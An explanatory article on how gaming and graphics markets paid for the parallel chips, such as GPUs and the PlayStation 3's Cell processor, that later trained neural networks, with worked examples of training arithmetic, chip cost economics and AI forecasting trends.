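# AI breakthroughs that grow out of gaming, graphics, search and entertainment markets

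## What counts as a breakthrough from outside AI research

Some of the technology behind modern artificial intelligence (AI) grew out of markets whose buyers wanted something else. The clearest example is the graphics card, which people bought to make video games look better. Its main part is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, called games "a huge and competitive market" that had driven down the price of the hardware. In the 2000s a few researchers began using the cards to train neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image generators. In 2012 three researchers used two gaming cards to train a network that won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. GPUs have since become the standard hardware for AI, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and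 colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* Nvidia, which sells most of them, had a market value of $4.5 trillion in early 2026.

Cases like this suggest that outside markets produce technology that matters for AI, and that this makes sudden advances in AI hard to anticipate, because the people who track AI mostly watch AI laboratories. An outside market is one whose buyers want something other than AI, but whose spending produces technology that AI later uses.

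The first claim is worth testing only for specialised markets, where buyers paid for something that general computing did not provide and that AI researchers could not have paid for themselves. The literal definition of an outside market also includes office computers, which would make the claim trivially true, since AI research ran on ordinary computers for decades. The chips that engineers built specially for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s provide some evidence for the narrower claim. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) attributes their short lives to the cost of custom silicon and the lack of a consumer market to support it.

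Graphics chips were sold openly and improved year after year, so an important contribution need not be sudden. A gradual advance can also be hard to foresee. *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* (Peddie, 2026) describes a steady progression over five decades in which each generation solved a piece of the problem, "often with no recognition of where the work was taking us".

### What training a neural network involves

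A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The weights, which the network learns, start out random, so the first outputs are useless. During training, a program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, works out how each weight affected the error, and shifts every weight a little to reduce the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples.

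A network with a single weight can illustrate one training step. Suppose the input is 3, the weight is 0.5 and the right answer is 3. The output is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A common measure of error is half the squared difference, which gives ½ × (1.5 − 3)² = 1.125. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is (1.5 − 3) × 3 = −4.5, which is negative, so a larger weight would reduce the error. The program subtracts a small fraction of the slope from the weight. If that fraction is one tenth, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the output rises to 2.85 and the error falls to about 0.01. In a network with many layers, the program calculates the slopes one layer at a time, working back from the output, a method called backpropagation.

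Large networks have billions of weights and process many examples together, and this is where matrices come in. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Take a layer of two units with two inputs each, and two examples. Put the weights of each unit in a row of the left-hand matrix and the numbers of each example in a column of the right-hand one:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\times5+2\times7&1\times6+2\times8\\3\times5+4\times7&3\times6+4\times8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

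Each entry on the right is one unit's total for one example. Computing all the entries takes eight multiplications and four additions. No multiplication depends on the result of another, so all eight can run at the same time. The additions have to wait for the multiplications but not for each other, so they can also run at the same time. A machine with eight arithmetic units can therefore finish in two steps, instead of the twelve needed by a machine that does one operation at a time.

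Larger matrices involve far more work that can be done at once. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion independent multiplications. The arithmetic also grows faster than the data, since doubling the sides of the matrices means eight times as many operations but only four times as many numbers to fetch from memory. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, this is a large part of why AI designers favor networks that consist mainly of matrix multiplication.

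*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) explains that during training, each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass, because the program needs gradients for both the layer's weights and its inputs. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) counted the operations in training one layer of BERT, a language model from Google, and found that matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. The other operations involve little arithmetic but move a lot of data to and from memory.

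### Processors and what they cost

A computer's general-purpose processor, the central processing unit (CPU), is designed to run sequences of varied instructions quickly, where each step may depend on the last and the program may branch at any point. Nvidia's programming guide compares CPUs and GPUs by how they run threads, which are sequences of operations carried out in order. A CPU runs a few tens of threads at once and finishes each as fast as possible. A GPU runs thousands, each more slowly, but does much more work in total for a similar price and power use. It can do this because more of its transistors are used for arithmetic, while a CPU uses a large share of its transistors to store data close at hand and control the order of instructions.

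Hooker identifies memory as another handicap of the CPU. Data passes between processor and memory one item at a time along a single channel, and the matrix multiplications of a deep network quickly used up its bandwidth.

Games need the parallel arithmetic that GPUs provide because a picture has many pixels, and the color of one seldom depends on the color of its neighbor. Rotating an object in a three-dimensional scene also means multiplying the position of every corner by the same small matrix. Schmidhuber notes in his survey that training neural networks requires the same fast matrix and vector multiplications as rendering a convincing virtual world, and that GPUs could speed up training by a factor of 50 or more. Because GPUs run thousands of slow threads at once, they help when work can be split into independent pieces, but not when each step needs the result of the one before.

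Researchers had to be able to afford a chip to use it, so its price mattered as well as its speed. The usual measure is price-performance, the amount of computation a given sum buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) expresses it as calculations per second for each inflation-adjusted dollar of a chip's price. A newer chip can therefore cost much more than an older one and still be a better buy. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computation.

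### How forecasters extend a trend

Many forecasts of AI progress are based on trends like this one. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, describes how forecasters pick an indicator, estimate how fast it changes, and calculate when it will cross some threshold. The indicator can be the price-performance of chips, the amount of computation used in training, or the best models' score on a test.

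Choosing which trend to use takes the most judgment. Suppose a training run costs $100 million today, and a forecaster wants to know when better chips alone will bring that down to $1 million. Performance per dollar has to rise a hundredfold. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted growth rates to Nvidia's datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025, and the rates depended heavily on the kind of arithmetic. Performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year with 16-bit numbers and 31.3% with 32-bit numbers. With 64-bit numbers, which scientists use when they need high precision, it grew by only 4.9% a year on the chips that had few circuits for them. If those rates continued, the hundredfold gain would take about 13, 17 or 96 years.

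The 16-bit figure is the relevant one for AI, because neural networks work well with low-precision numbers. But Nvidia's datacenter chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to use 32-bit speeds for the earlier ones. Part of the fast trend therefore comes from changes Nvidia made to its chips after AI had become one of their uses, and nobody could have calculated that rate from the data available in 2007.

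The choice of period matters as well. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of newly sold AI chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. It grew by 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Measured growth in AI capability also depends on the period chosen. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the original trend as a doubling around every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* finds about tenfold growth a year using only data from 2024 onwards. At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Reaching a working month of 160 hours would take almost three years at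 the slower rate and a year and a half at the faster one.

A forecaster also has to choose the shape of the curve, and the data may not help much. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports four models that fit METR's results about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but very different forecasts.

Extending a trend also leaves out its causes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) projects a gain of 1.65 units over three years on its scale of AI capability by extending a trend of 0.55 units a year, and acknowledges that this method doesn't account for what drives the trend. The same method would have given a slightly low forecast in September 2024. Extrapolating from past results captures the effect of cheap gaming chips as long as the chips keep improving, even if the forecaster doesn't know that gamers paid for them. But it can't anticipate a contribution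 that AI researchers have not yet begun to use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, therefore recommends supplementing the usual extrapolation with monitoring that can detect breaks in a trend.

### What an outside market supplies

For the two claims, a breakthrough is an advance that lets AI researchers do something they previously could not do or could not afford. An outside market can supply hardware, data, environments or techniques for it.

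GPUs belong to the hardware category. AI developers buy hardware in the ordinary way, and it usually improves as fast as chip designers and factories can work, so price lists show the change as it happens. Some scholars of innovation use the term "technological speciation" for such a technology's move into a new use.

Data means recordings of things people did for their own reasons, such as the videos they post or the games they play. Environments are simulated worlds, often from games, in which an AI system can act and see what happens. Both can be valuable even when they are plentiful and inexpensive, and a large collection may be publicly available for years before anyone trains a network on it. Peddie recounts that in 2012 a team at Google trained a network on 10 million images from YouTube videos, which people had posted to entertain each other, and it learned to recognise cats without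 labelled images. Hooker notes that the experiment ran on 16,000 CPU cores, and that a year later another group managed the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The second experiment needed far fewer processors because it used GPUs, which came from the games market.

A technique is a way of doing something, such as wording a request so that a language model gives a better answer. It needs no factory, and a person can share it in a message. Techniques are therefore the most likely of these supplies to bring a change within days, at least where a model that responds to them already exists.

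### Three meanings of "outside"

People who say that an advance came from outside AI research can mean quite different things by it.

People who say a breakthrough came from outside AI research may mean that it came from another field. The engineers who designed graphics chips, for example, were professionals with large budgets, but they worked on graphics. Anyone could follow their progress by reading the trade press or looking at the products on sale. A forecaster who read only AI papers would have missed that progress, but could have learned of it by reading other sources.

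"Outside" can also mean unpublished. The people doing the work may well be AI researchers, but their employer keeps the results to itself. A search company or a trading firm can have good commercial reasons to do that, and wider reading will not uncover unreleased results. Chip companies are secretive too. Hooker describes their research culture as closely guarded, since a leak can decide whether a firm survives. Still, a company that sells chips has to tell its customers roughly what they can do, and Nvidia used to publish very detailed descriptions of its designs. Del Sozzo and colleagues found the documents for the most recent chips less complete and had to infer some of the figures.

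The third meaning of "outside" is outside professional research. Players and hobbyists have no laboratory and usually don't plan to write a paper. They may share what they find publicly, in a forum post or a chat channel, but without the controlled comparison a researcher would need to judge whether it works. It is hard for a forecaster to notice the useful post among thousands of others and to take it seriously.

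A single case may meet only one of these descriptions. The graphics chip came from outside the AI field, but a professional industry developed it and sold it openly. A search company's secret neural network is outside publication but within the AI field. A player who posts a new way of prompting a language model is outside professional research but has made the method public.

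## How game sales paid for fast parallel chips

A chip company has to pay for a design before it sells a single copy, and it recovers the money from the copies it sells afterwards. The average cost of a copy is

$$c=\frac{F}{N}+v$$

where *F* is the cost of the design, *N* is the number of copies sold and *v* is the cost of producing each one. Suppose a design costs $50 million. If the company sells 1,000 research machines with one chip each, every machine has to bring in $50,000 for the design alone. If it sells 10 million graphics cards, the design adds $5 to the cost of each.

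The $50 million is realistic for an ordinary chip. Hooker writes that a next-generation chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. The leading chips for games cost far more to develop. Nvidia spent four years and $475 million on the G80, its top graphics chip of late 2006, according to AnandTech's *G80*. Sony, Toshiba and IBM together invested about $400 million in designing Cell, the processor of the PlayStation 3 game console, according to *Introduction to the Cell multiprocessor* by Kahle, Day and colleagues, who worked on the project.

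| Design | Design cost | Per copy, 1,000 copies | Per copy, 10 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | $50 million | $50,000 | $5 |
| Cell | $400 million | $400,000 | $40 |
| G80 | $475 million | $475,000 | $47.50 |

Graphics cards sold in large enough numbers to cover such sums. Companies shipped 21.8 million of them in the third quarter of 2006 for $4.97 billion, or about $228 each, according to Jon Peddie Research figures in *Graphics Card Volumes Up, Dollar Sales Down* (Patrizio, 2007). The firm counted 75.3 million cards in 2009 and 72.8 million in 2010.

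Many of those buyers did not want the newest chip, and some did not play games. Peddie told Patrizio that enthusiasts who insisted on the fastest card made up only about 4% of the market, or three to five million people. If each of them had bought one G80 card, the design cost would have been between $95 and $158 per card. Nvidia and its main rival, ATI, designed for these enthusiasts first and sold the same technology to everyone else later, so one year's top chip became the next year's midrange chip. By January 2007, a three-year-old ATI card that Peddie still rated highly cost $125.

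### The learning curve

Production also gets cheaper with volume, because engineers and workers find faster methods and waste less material. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, described the pattern for aircraft in 1936. Each time the total number produced doubles, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage. In symbols, Wright's law is

$$v(x)=v(1)\,x^{-b}$$

where *x* is the number of units produced so far, *v*(1) is the cost of the first and *b* sets the speed of learning. Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2 to the power −*b*. If *b* is 0.322, that factor is 0.8, a saving of 20% per doubling. Going from the thousandth unit to the ten-millionth takes about 13.3 doublings, which cuts the cost to about 5% of what it was. A chip that cost $1,000 to make at the start of that range would cost about $52 at the end.

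The law fits graphics cards only loosely, because it describes a company making the same product over and over, while Nvidia and ATI brought out a much faster chip every year. There is also little sign that the typical card became cheap. GfxSpeak's *Shipments of graphics add-in boards increase for third quarter in a row* (2024) puts total sales since 2000 at more than 2.3 billion cards worth about $482 billion. That averages about $210 a card, close to the 2006 figure, so buyers mostly got more computation for similar money.

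Card sales weren't growing fast enough to explain the improvement either. When annual sales are flat, the cumulative total doubles after the second year, the fourth and the eighth, so the savings come more and more slowly. Annual shipments were roughly flat in the late 2000s and have since dropped. I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-In Board Shipments Drop to 11M in Q4 2025* (2026) gives 11.5 million for the quarter, about half the number in the autumn of 2006. Chip manufacturers, however, learn from everything they make, and Cell, the G80 and ATI's best chip of 2006 all used the same generation of manufacturing technology, known as 90-nanometer. The games market itself contributed mainly through the first term of the cost formula, since it paid for a new design every year.

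### Why graphics chips improved faster than CPUs

*A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2007) gives the best contemporary figures on the pace of improvement. The number of pixels that graphics chips could draw per second grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, and the number of vertices (the corners of the shapes in a scene) they could process grew by a factor of 2.3. CPU performance grew by a factor of about 1.4. Over six years, these rates would multiply pixel output by 24 and vertex processing by 148, but CPU performance by only 7.5.

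Training a neural network takes a lot of arithmetic, and graphics cards were far ahead of CPUs there too. In October 2006 an Nvidia GeForce 7900 GTX cost $378 and could move 51.2 gigabytes of data per second to and from its memory. A similarly priced ATI card sustained 240 GFLOPS, or billions of floating-point calculations per second. Owens and colleagues compared them with a dual-core Pentium, one of Intel's fastest desktop processors, which had figures of 8.5 gigabytes per second and 25.6 GFLOPS. The Nvidia card therefore had six times the Pentium's memory bandwidth, and the ATI card had more than nine times its arithmetic speed. The second ratio probably understates the card's advantage, because the Pentium's speed is a theoretical maximum and the card's is a measurement.

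The performance gap between graphics cards and CPUs had widened fast. The first version of *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2005) reports that in June 2005 a $447 ATI card sustained 63 GFLOPS, about four times the theoretical 14.8 GFLOPS of a Pentium 4. Over the next sixteen months, the price of one GFLOPS on an ATI card fell from about $7 to about $1.60. The 2005 version also describes graphics performance as "roughly doubling every six months", which would be a fourfold gain each year. The same paragraph gives yearly factors of only 1.7 to 2.3, and the 2007 version omits the six-month claim.

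Advances in fabrication reached CPUs and graphics chips at the same rate, so Owens and colleagues attribute their divergence to how designers used the extra transistors. CPU designers used many of them for circuits that predict which way a program will branch or look for instructions the chip can safely run early. Graphics designers could add more arithmetic units instead. ATI's top card of 2006 had 48 processors for pixels and eight for vertices.

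Kahle and colleagues give an example of the limits CPU designers were facing. Suppose a processor waits 1,024 clock cycles for data from memory and can have eight 128-byte requests under way at once. It then receives 8 × 128 = 1,024 bytes every 1,024 cycles, or one byte per cycle. Faster arithmetic doesn't help a processor that is waiting for data, and a conventional CPU seldom has even eight such requests under way. The Cell team therefore designed a chip that keeps many more memory requests under way at once.

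Some of the growth in graphics chips came from making them bigger. The G80 had 681 million transistors, according to AnandTech, and Nvidia's previous top chip had 278 million. Both used a 90-nanometer process, so Nvidia fit in almost two and a half times as many transistors without finer manufacturing. A larger chip costs more to produce, but Nvidia could sell it because enthusiasts would pay for the extra speed.

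### Parallel machines without a mass market

AI researchers had asked for parallel hardware long before they could buy it in a shop. Hooker traces the argument that neural networks need massive parallelism to essays from the early 1980s. Several groups built parallel machines. The best known, Thinking Machines' Connection Machine of 1985, suited the logic-based programs that dominated AI at the time better than it suited neural networks. Short-lived neural-network chips came afterwards, including an analog one in 1991 and HiPNeT-1 later in the decade.

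In 1993, Thinking Machines' CM-5 gave Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, the fastest supercomputer in the world. But the company depended on money from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and went bankrupt after that money ran out.

A maker with few customers also had to keep ahead of improving CPUs. Suppose engineers spend two and a half years building a neural-network chip designed to be ten times as fast as the best CPU available when they start. If CPUs get 1.4 times as fast each year, the finished chip is only about 4.3 times as fast as the best CPU, and CPUs catch up a little over four years later. Staying ahead requires designing another chip, which costs tens of millions of dollars, more than sales of a few hundred machines will cover. Nvidia and ATI faced the same pressure but could afford a new chip every year.

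Besides the lack of a consumer market, Hooker blames the lack of shared software, which meant that work on one machine did little for the users of another. She gives no sales or cost figures for the individual machines, so it is hard to tell how much each problem mattered, but the cost arithmetic suggests that good software alone would not have saved the machines.

### Game-console chips in supercomputers

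In 2008 Los Alamos took the speed record again, using a variant of the PlayStation 3's Cell processor. Sony had approached IBM in 2000 with the idea of a machine 1,000 times as powerful as the PlayStation 2, and the partners settled on a target of 100 times for Cell. The chip combined one general-purpose core with eight simpler processors for parallel arithmetic. It was developed for entertainment, though Kahle and colleagues also wanted it to be useful more widely.

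ADTmag's *IBM Computer Achieves Petaflop Performance* (2008) reported that the Los Alamos machine, Roadrunner, contained 12,960 Cell processors and 6,948 conventional ones from AMD. It was the first computer to sustain a petaflop, a million billion calculations per second, and was more than twice as fast as the previous record holder. In its fact sheet *Roadrunner*, Los Alamos National Laboratory put the cost of the whole project at about $120 million and credited off-the-shelf components with making it much cheaper than a one-of-a-kind machine. Designing Cell had cost more than three times as much. If Los Alamos had been the only customer, the design cost would have been about $31,000 per chip.

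Los Alamos still could not use the PlayStation 3's chip unchanged in its Roadrunner supercomputer. Games mostly need 32-bit numbers, and the console handled those about ten times as fast as the 64-bit numbers Los Alamos used to measure its record. IBM made a special version of the chip with five to six times the performance, according to ADTmag. Console sales had paid for the original chip, but scientific computing needed further engineering. Roadrunner led the world ranking for a year, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009*. It shut down on March 31, 2013, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *End of the road for Roadrunner* (2013).

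The US Air Force Research Laboratory used actual game consoles in its Condor cluster in Rome, New York, which linked 1,716 PlayStation 3s to ordinary servers. The project cost $2 million. Mark Barnell, who ran it, said in an interview for *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input* (Graham, 2010) that the cheapest comparable supercomputers cost $50 million to $80 million, which would be 25 to 40 times as much. In another account, from Griffiss Business Park, he estimated that a custom-built machine would have cost ten times as much as Condor.

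The laboratory's own measurements show a smaller advantage. Barnell, Wu and Linderman (2013), in *Integration, Development and Performance of the 500 TFLOPS Heterogeneous Cluster (Condor)*, timed the same radar-imaging program on a console and on a server with Intel processors. The $380 console reached 35 GFLOPS and the $3,000 server reached 56, but the console cost about $11 per GFLOPS against $53 for the server, and used about a third of the power for the same amount of calculation. The team had tuned the program for the purpose, but a fivefold saving is still large.

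The cluster's advertised speed of 500 trillion calculations per second included the servers and their Nvidia GPUs as well as the consoles. At the speed measured on the radar program, all the consoles together would deliver about 60 trillion.

One of Condor's uses was running an AI program that read damaged text. The consoles recognized characters with a simple neural-network model, and the servers then worked out the likely words and sentences. The program processed 16 to 20 scanned pages a second. According to Barnell, when 20% to 30% of the characters on a page were missing, it could restore the page with about 99.9% accuracy.

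But Sony made the PlayStation 3 for people who wanted to play games, so a laboratory that needed 1,700 had little influence over the supply. By the time the laboratory had its money in 2009, the consoles were hard to find, and it bought as many as it could get.

### Public money behind computer graphics

Game buyers paid for the annual redesigns, but many of the ideas the first graphics chips relied on came from government-funded university research. Several studies from the US National Academies document this, including the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). ARPA (now DARPA) gave the University of Utah $10 million for research on interactive graphics between 1968 and 1975. The National Science Foundation's yearly spending on graphics rose from $93,000 in 1966 to $1.8 million in 1985.

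To produce realistic images, the Utah group had to work out which surfaces a viewer can see and how light falls on them. One method they developed, the Z-buffer, stores the distance to the nearest surface drawn so far at each pixel and changes the pixel's color only if a new surface is closer. Another, Henri Gouraud's smooth shading, calculates the brightness at the corners of a shape and fills in the values between them. If one end of an edge has a brightness of 20 and the other 80, the midpoint gets 50. Both methods repeat a small calculation for every pixel, which suits parallel hardware. The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) describes them as now universal in graphics hardware and software.

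James Clark's career shows most clearly how public research led to graphics chips. He earned his doctorate at Utah in 1974. At Stanford, again with DARPA's support, he developed the Geometry Engine, a chip for the calculations behind three-dimensional images. He patented it in 1981 and used it as the basis for Silicon Graphics, which he co-founded the following year. The company reported revenue of $3.66 billion in 1997. Nolan Bushnell, who founded the games company Atari, also graduated from Utah, and the National Research Council traces at least 11 companies to the program.

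The National Research Council doubts that industry would have done this research on its own. Companies seldom pay for research that will take more than five to seven years to produce results, and both Bell Laboratories and General Electric gave up early leads in commercial simulation. The games business was also an unreliable sponsor at the time. Atari lost $536 million in 1983, and its research laboratory closed. Most of the laboratory's virtual-reality researchers moved to federal laboratories or found government contracts.

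This evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. The council was arguing for federal research funding, and so was McCracken, the chief executive of Silicon Graphics, in *Computer Graphics*. His company had grown out of federally funded research. Even he claimed only that graphics would have developed "much more slowly" without public support, and perhaps not mainly in the United States. The payments to Utah and the resulting work are well documented, but how long industry would have taken on its own is a guess.

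The graphics chip came partly from research, though not from AI research. Companies took over most of the work on the chips after some early university designs, such as a 1981 project in North Carolina that combined memory for pixels with the circuits to process them. The National Academies describe the demand from games and films for cheap performance as "insatiable". Nvidia spent about ten times as much on designing the G80 as Utah received over seven years, even after adjusting Utah's $10 million for roughly fivefold inflation.

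## How graphics chips came to train neural networks

The graphics chips of the mid-1990s could not train neural networks because their circuits carried out only a fixed set of drawing operations. Over the next decade, chip companies made them programmable, gave them more accurate arithmetic and finally let people write ordinary programs for them. Game developers wanted the first two changes. The third, which came with Nvidia's CUDA system in 2007, mattered more to scientists.

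### From fixed drawing circuits to small programs

A game describes each object as a mesh of triangles, and a graphics chip turns the triangles into a picture in several stages, called the graphics pipeline. One stage works out where the corners of each triangle fall on the screen. Another finds the pixels each triangle covers. The chip then calculates a color for every covered pixel, often by looking it up in a texture, which is an image stored in the card's memory, such as a photograph of bricks for a wall. A final stage combines the results into the finished picture. Each stage has its own circuits, so several triangles can be in progress at once.

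Early graphics chips had a fixed pipeline. Developers could choose a texture or the color of a light, but they couldn't change the formula that combined them. According to Owens and colleagues, these chips also produced only 8-bit colors, which allow 256 levels each of red, green and blue. That is enough for a screen but too coarse for training a neural network. If a weight can take only 256 values between 0 and 1, the smallest possible change is about 0.004, so a correction of 0.001 rounds to zero.

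Film artists could already control how each surface responded to light by writing small programs, called shaders, for Pixar's RenderMan software, but RenderMan drew each frame slowly. Game developers wanted similar control in real time. Nvidia moved towards this in 1999 with circuits that could combine textures and colors in a limited number of ways. Fully programmable shaders followed around 2001, and Peddie describes them as researchers' first opportunity to use the chips for something other than graphics.

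A pixel shader could read from anywhere in the card's memory but write only to its own pixel. It had little ability to branch, and some chips calculated both branches and threw one result away. Because of these restrictions, no pixel depended on another, so the chip could process many at once and in any order. Owens and colleagues cite word processing as a task that GPUs would probably never suit. The restrictions hinder a neural network much less, because its main calculation hardly branches and every result has a fixed place in a table.

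ATI's Radeon 9700 brought floating-point arithmetic to the pixel stage in 2002. A floating-point number stores a fixed number of significant digits and, separately, the position of the point, so it can represent both very large and very small values. Games benefited because a sunlit window can be thousands of times brighter than a dark corner, and because rounding errors build up in a long shader. For neural networks, floating-point numbers made it possible to make small corrections to the weights.

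ATI's number format was slightly too coarse for training neural networks. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained the same kind of network on an ATI card with 24-bit numbers and an Nvidia card with 32-bit numbers (*Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, 2005). The ATI card was faster, but its network made about twice as many errors. The ATI format had 16 bits for the digits of each number, so the next value above 1 was about 1.000015, and adding 0.000005 to a weight of 1 changed nothing. The 32-bit format has steps of about 0.0000001 just above 1, so it preserves the correction. For running a trained network, 24 bits were plenty.

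### A neural-network layer as a rectangle

Early users of GPGPU, the use of graphics chips for other calculations, had to write their calculations as drawing operations. In the method that Owens and colleagues describe in their survey, programmers stored the data as textures and drew a rectangle with one pixel for each result. *GPU implementation of neural networks* (Oh and Jung, 2004) applied this method to a neural network.

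Take a layer with two units and three examples. Each unit has two weights and a bias, a learned constant that the program adds to its total. With the weights on the left, the examples in the columns of the middle matrix and the biases on the right, the layer has to calculate

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&4\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\-3&-3&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

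and then pass each of the six totals *m* through the function 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. On a graphics card, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The program loads the weights as one texture, two pixels by two, and the examples as another, three pixels wide and two high. Each "color" is really a number from the network.
2. It tells the card to draw a rectangle three pixels wide and two high. Each corner carries two labels, one for a row of weights and one for a column of examples.
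3. The card finds the six pixels inside the rectangle and fills in the labels between the corners, exactly as it would stretch a brick texture across a wall. Every pixel now has a row and a column.
4. The card runs the same shader on all six pixels. For the bottom right pixel, the shader fetches the weights 1 and 0.5 and the inputs 4 and 1, and calculates 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5.
5. The card saves the six results as a new texture instead of displaying them. The program then draws a second rectangle, whose shader adds the biases and applies the function.

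The totals after adding the biases, and the final outputs, are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&2\\-0.5&-2&1.5\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.73&0.27&0.88\\0.38&0.12&0.82\end{pmatrix}$$

For a network with more layers, the output texture becomes the input for the next pair of rectangles. The largest texture on Oh and Jung's card was 2,048 pixels on each side, so one rectangle could hold more than four million results.

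Long sums were awkward because a shader could run only a limited number of instructions and could not pass a subtotal to its neighbor. Programmers commonly added the numbers in pairs, saved the subtotals as a texture half the size, and repeated. Adding 1,024 numbers this way takes ten passes. Training also needed shaders for the backward pass and for updating the weights. Steinkraus and colleagues used about twenty different shaders for a two-layer network.

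### Modest gains before CUDA

Oh and Jung used their method to find text in images. Their network looked at a window of 11 by 11 pixels and had 30 units in each hidden layer, for a few thousand weights in total. It ran about 20 times as fast on a Radeon 9700 Pro as on an unspecified CPU. Preparing the textures took 88% of the card's time, and the neural-network arithmetic took the other 12%. The network had already learned its weights, so the experiment didn't test whether a GPU could help with training.

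Steinkraus and colleagues trained neural networks on a graphics card, the Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra. Their largest network, with about 800,000 weights, learned to read handwritten digits 3.3 times as fast on the card as with ordinary code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. But Intel's math library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, which reduced the card's advantage to about 1.5 times. On a network with 200 hidden units, the Pentium with Intel's library was faster than the card.

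A year later, in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) found a similar pattern with convolutional networks, the type that later won the image-recognition contest. A convolutional layer applies one small table of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. The Microsoft researchers turned this into a matrix multiplication by copying the patch of image under each position into its own row of a matrix. A 2-by-2 filter fits at four positions on a 3-by-3 image, so the nine pixels become four rows of four numbers. The copying takes extra memory, but fast programs for multiplying matrices already existed.

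Combined with one of those programs, the rearrangement made training on a CPU 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast. A version written as pixel shaders for a GPU was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast, about a third faster than the improved CPU program. The networks were small by later standards; one had 133,780 weights, according to OpenGenus' *high performance cnn for document processing*, a summary of the paper.

Such gains hardly justified the trouble of writing everything as shaders, but Steinkraus and colleagues expected them to grow with each new generation of cards. One of the researchers had worked with several kinds of special hardware for machine learning, including analog chips, and they wrote that such projects typically end "in disaster" because of cost, obsolescence and poor software. A gaming card, by contrast, cost $200 to $500, and its successor would run the same code faster.

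### Brook and CUDA

Shader programming also required expertise in graphics. The languages made for game developers resembled C, a standard programming language, but programmers still had to work in terms of triangles and textures. Debugging tools were so poor that programmers often displayed intermediate results as colors and looked for anything odd in the picture.

*Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) offered a way around this. Brook, developed at Stanford University, added streams and kernels to C. A stream is a collection of data whose elements the chip can process in parallel, and a kernel is a function that runs on every element. Brook translated these into textures and shaders, so a programmer could write the layer in the example above as a few lines of arithmetic, without drawing a rectangle. Brook programs ran about as fast as handwritten GPU code and up to seven times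 as fast as CPU versions. One of the five test programs multiplied a matrix by a vector, which is the main step in running a neural network, but none of them was a neural network itself.

Brook hid the graphics hardware but could not remove its restrictions. Some of those disappeared with the next generation of chips, which had to support Direct3D 10, Microsoft's new standard for games. The standard required 32-bit integers, a common set of basic instructions for all shaders, and a new stage that could create extra shapes, for example to calculate shadows. It also allowed more flexible use of memory, which Owens and colleagues say GPGPU programmers had long requested. So games would have made the chips more general even without CUDA.

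Nvidia announced CUDA alongside one of those chips, the G80, in late 2006 and released CUDA the following year. It let people program the chip in a version of C without writing graphics code. It also let groups of threads share a small, fast memory and wait for one another, so they could add up a long sum together, which had taken pixel shaders several passes.

### Larger networks from 2009

The reported gains rose sharply in 2009. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng of Stanford worked with deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabeled data one layer at a time. They trained single layers 12 to 72 times as fast on a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small processors, as on a dual-core CPU. For the largest layer, which had 45 million parameters, the card processed a million examples in about 29 minutes, while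 the CPU took almost 35 hours. A large network needs tens of millions of examples, so training it on the CPU would have taken weeks or months.

Raina and colleagues compared the graphics card with the fastest CPU library they could find, which makes the result more convincing than a comparison with ordinary code. The speed-up rose from 16-fold for a layer with 4 million weights to 72-fold for one with 45 million. Per weight, the GPU became about 15% faster over that range and the CPU became almost four times slower. They credit the higher speed-up to better use of the GPU's parallelism, but their timings suggest that most of the increase came from the CPU slowing down.

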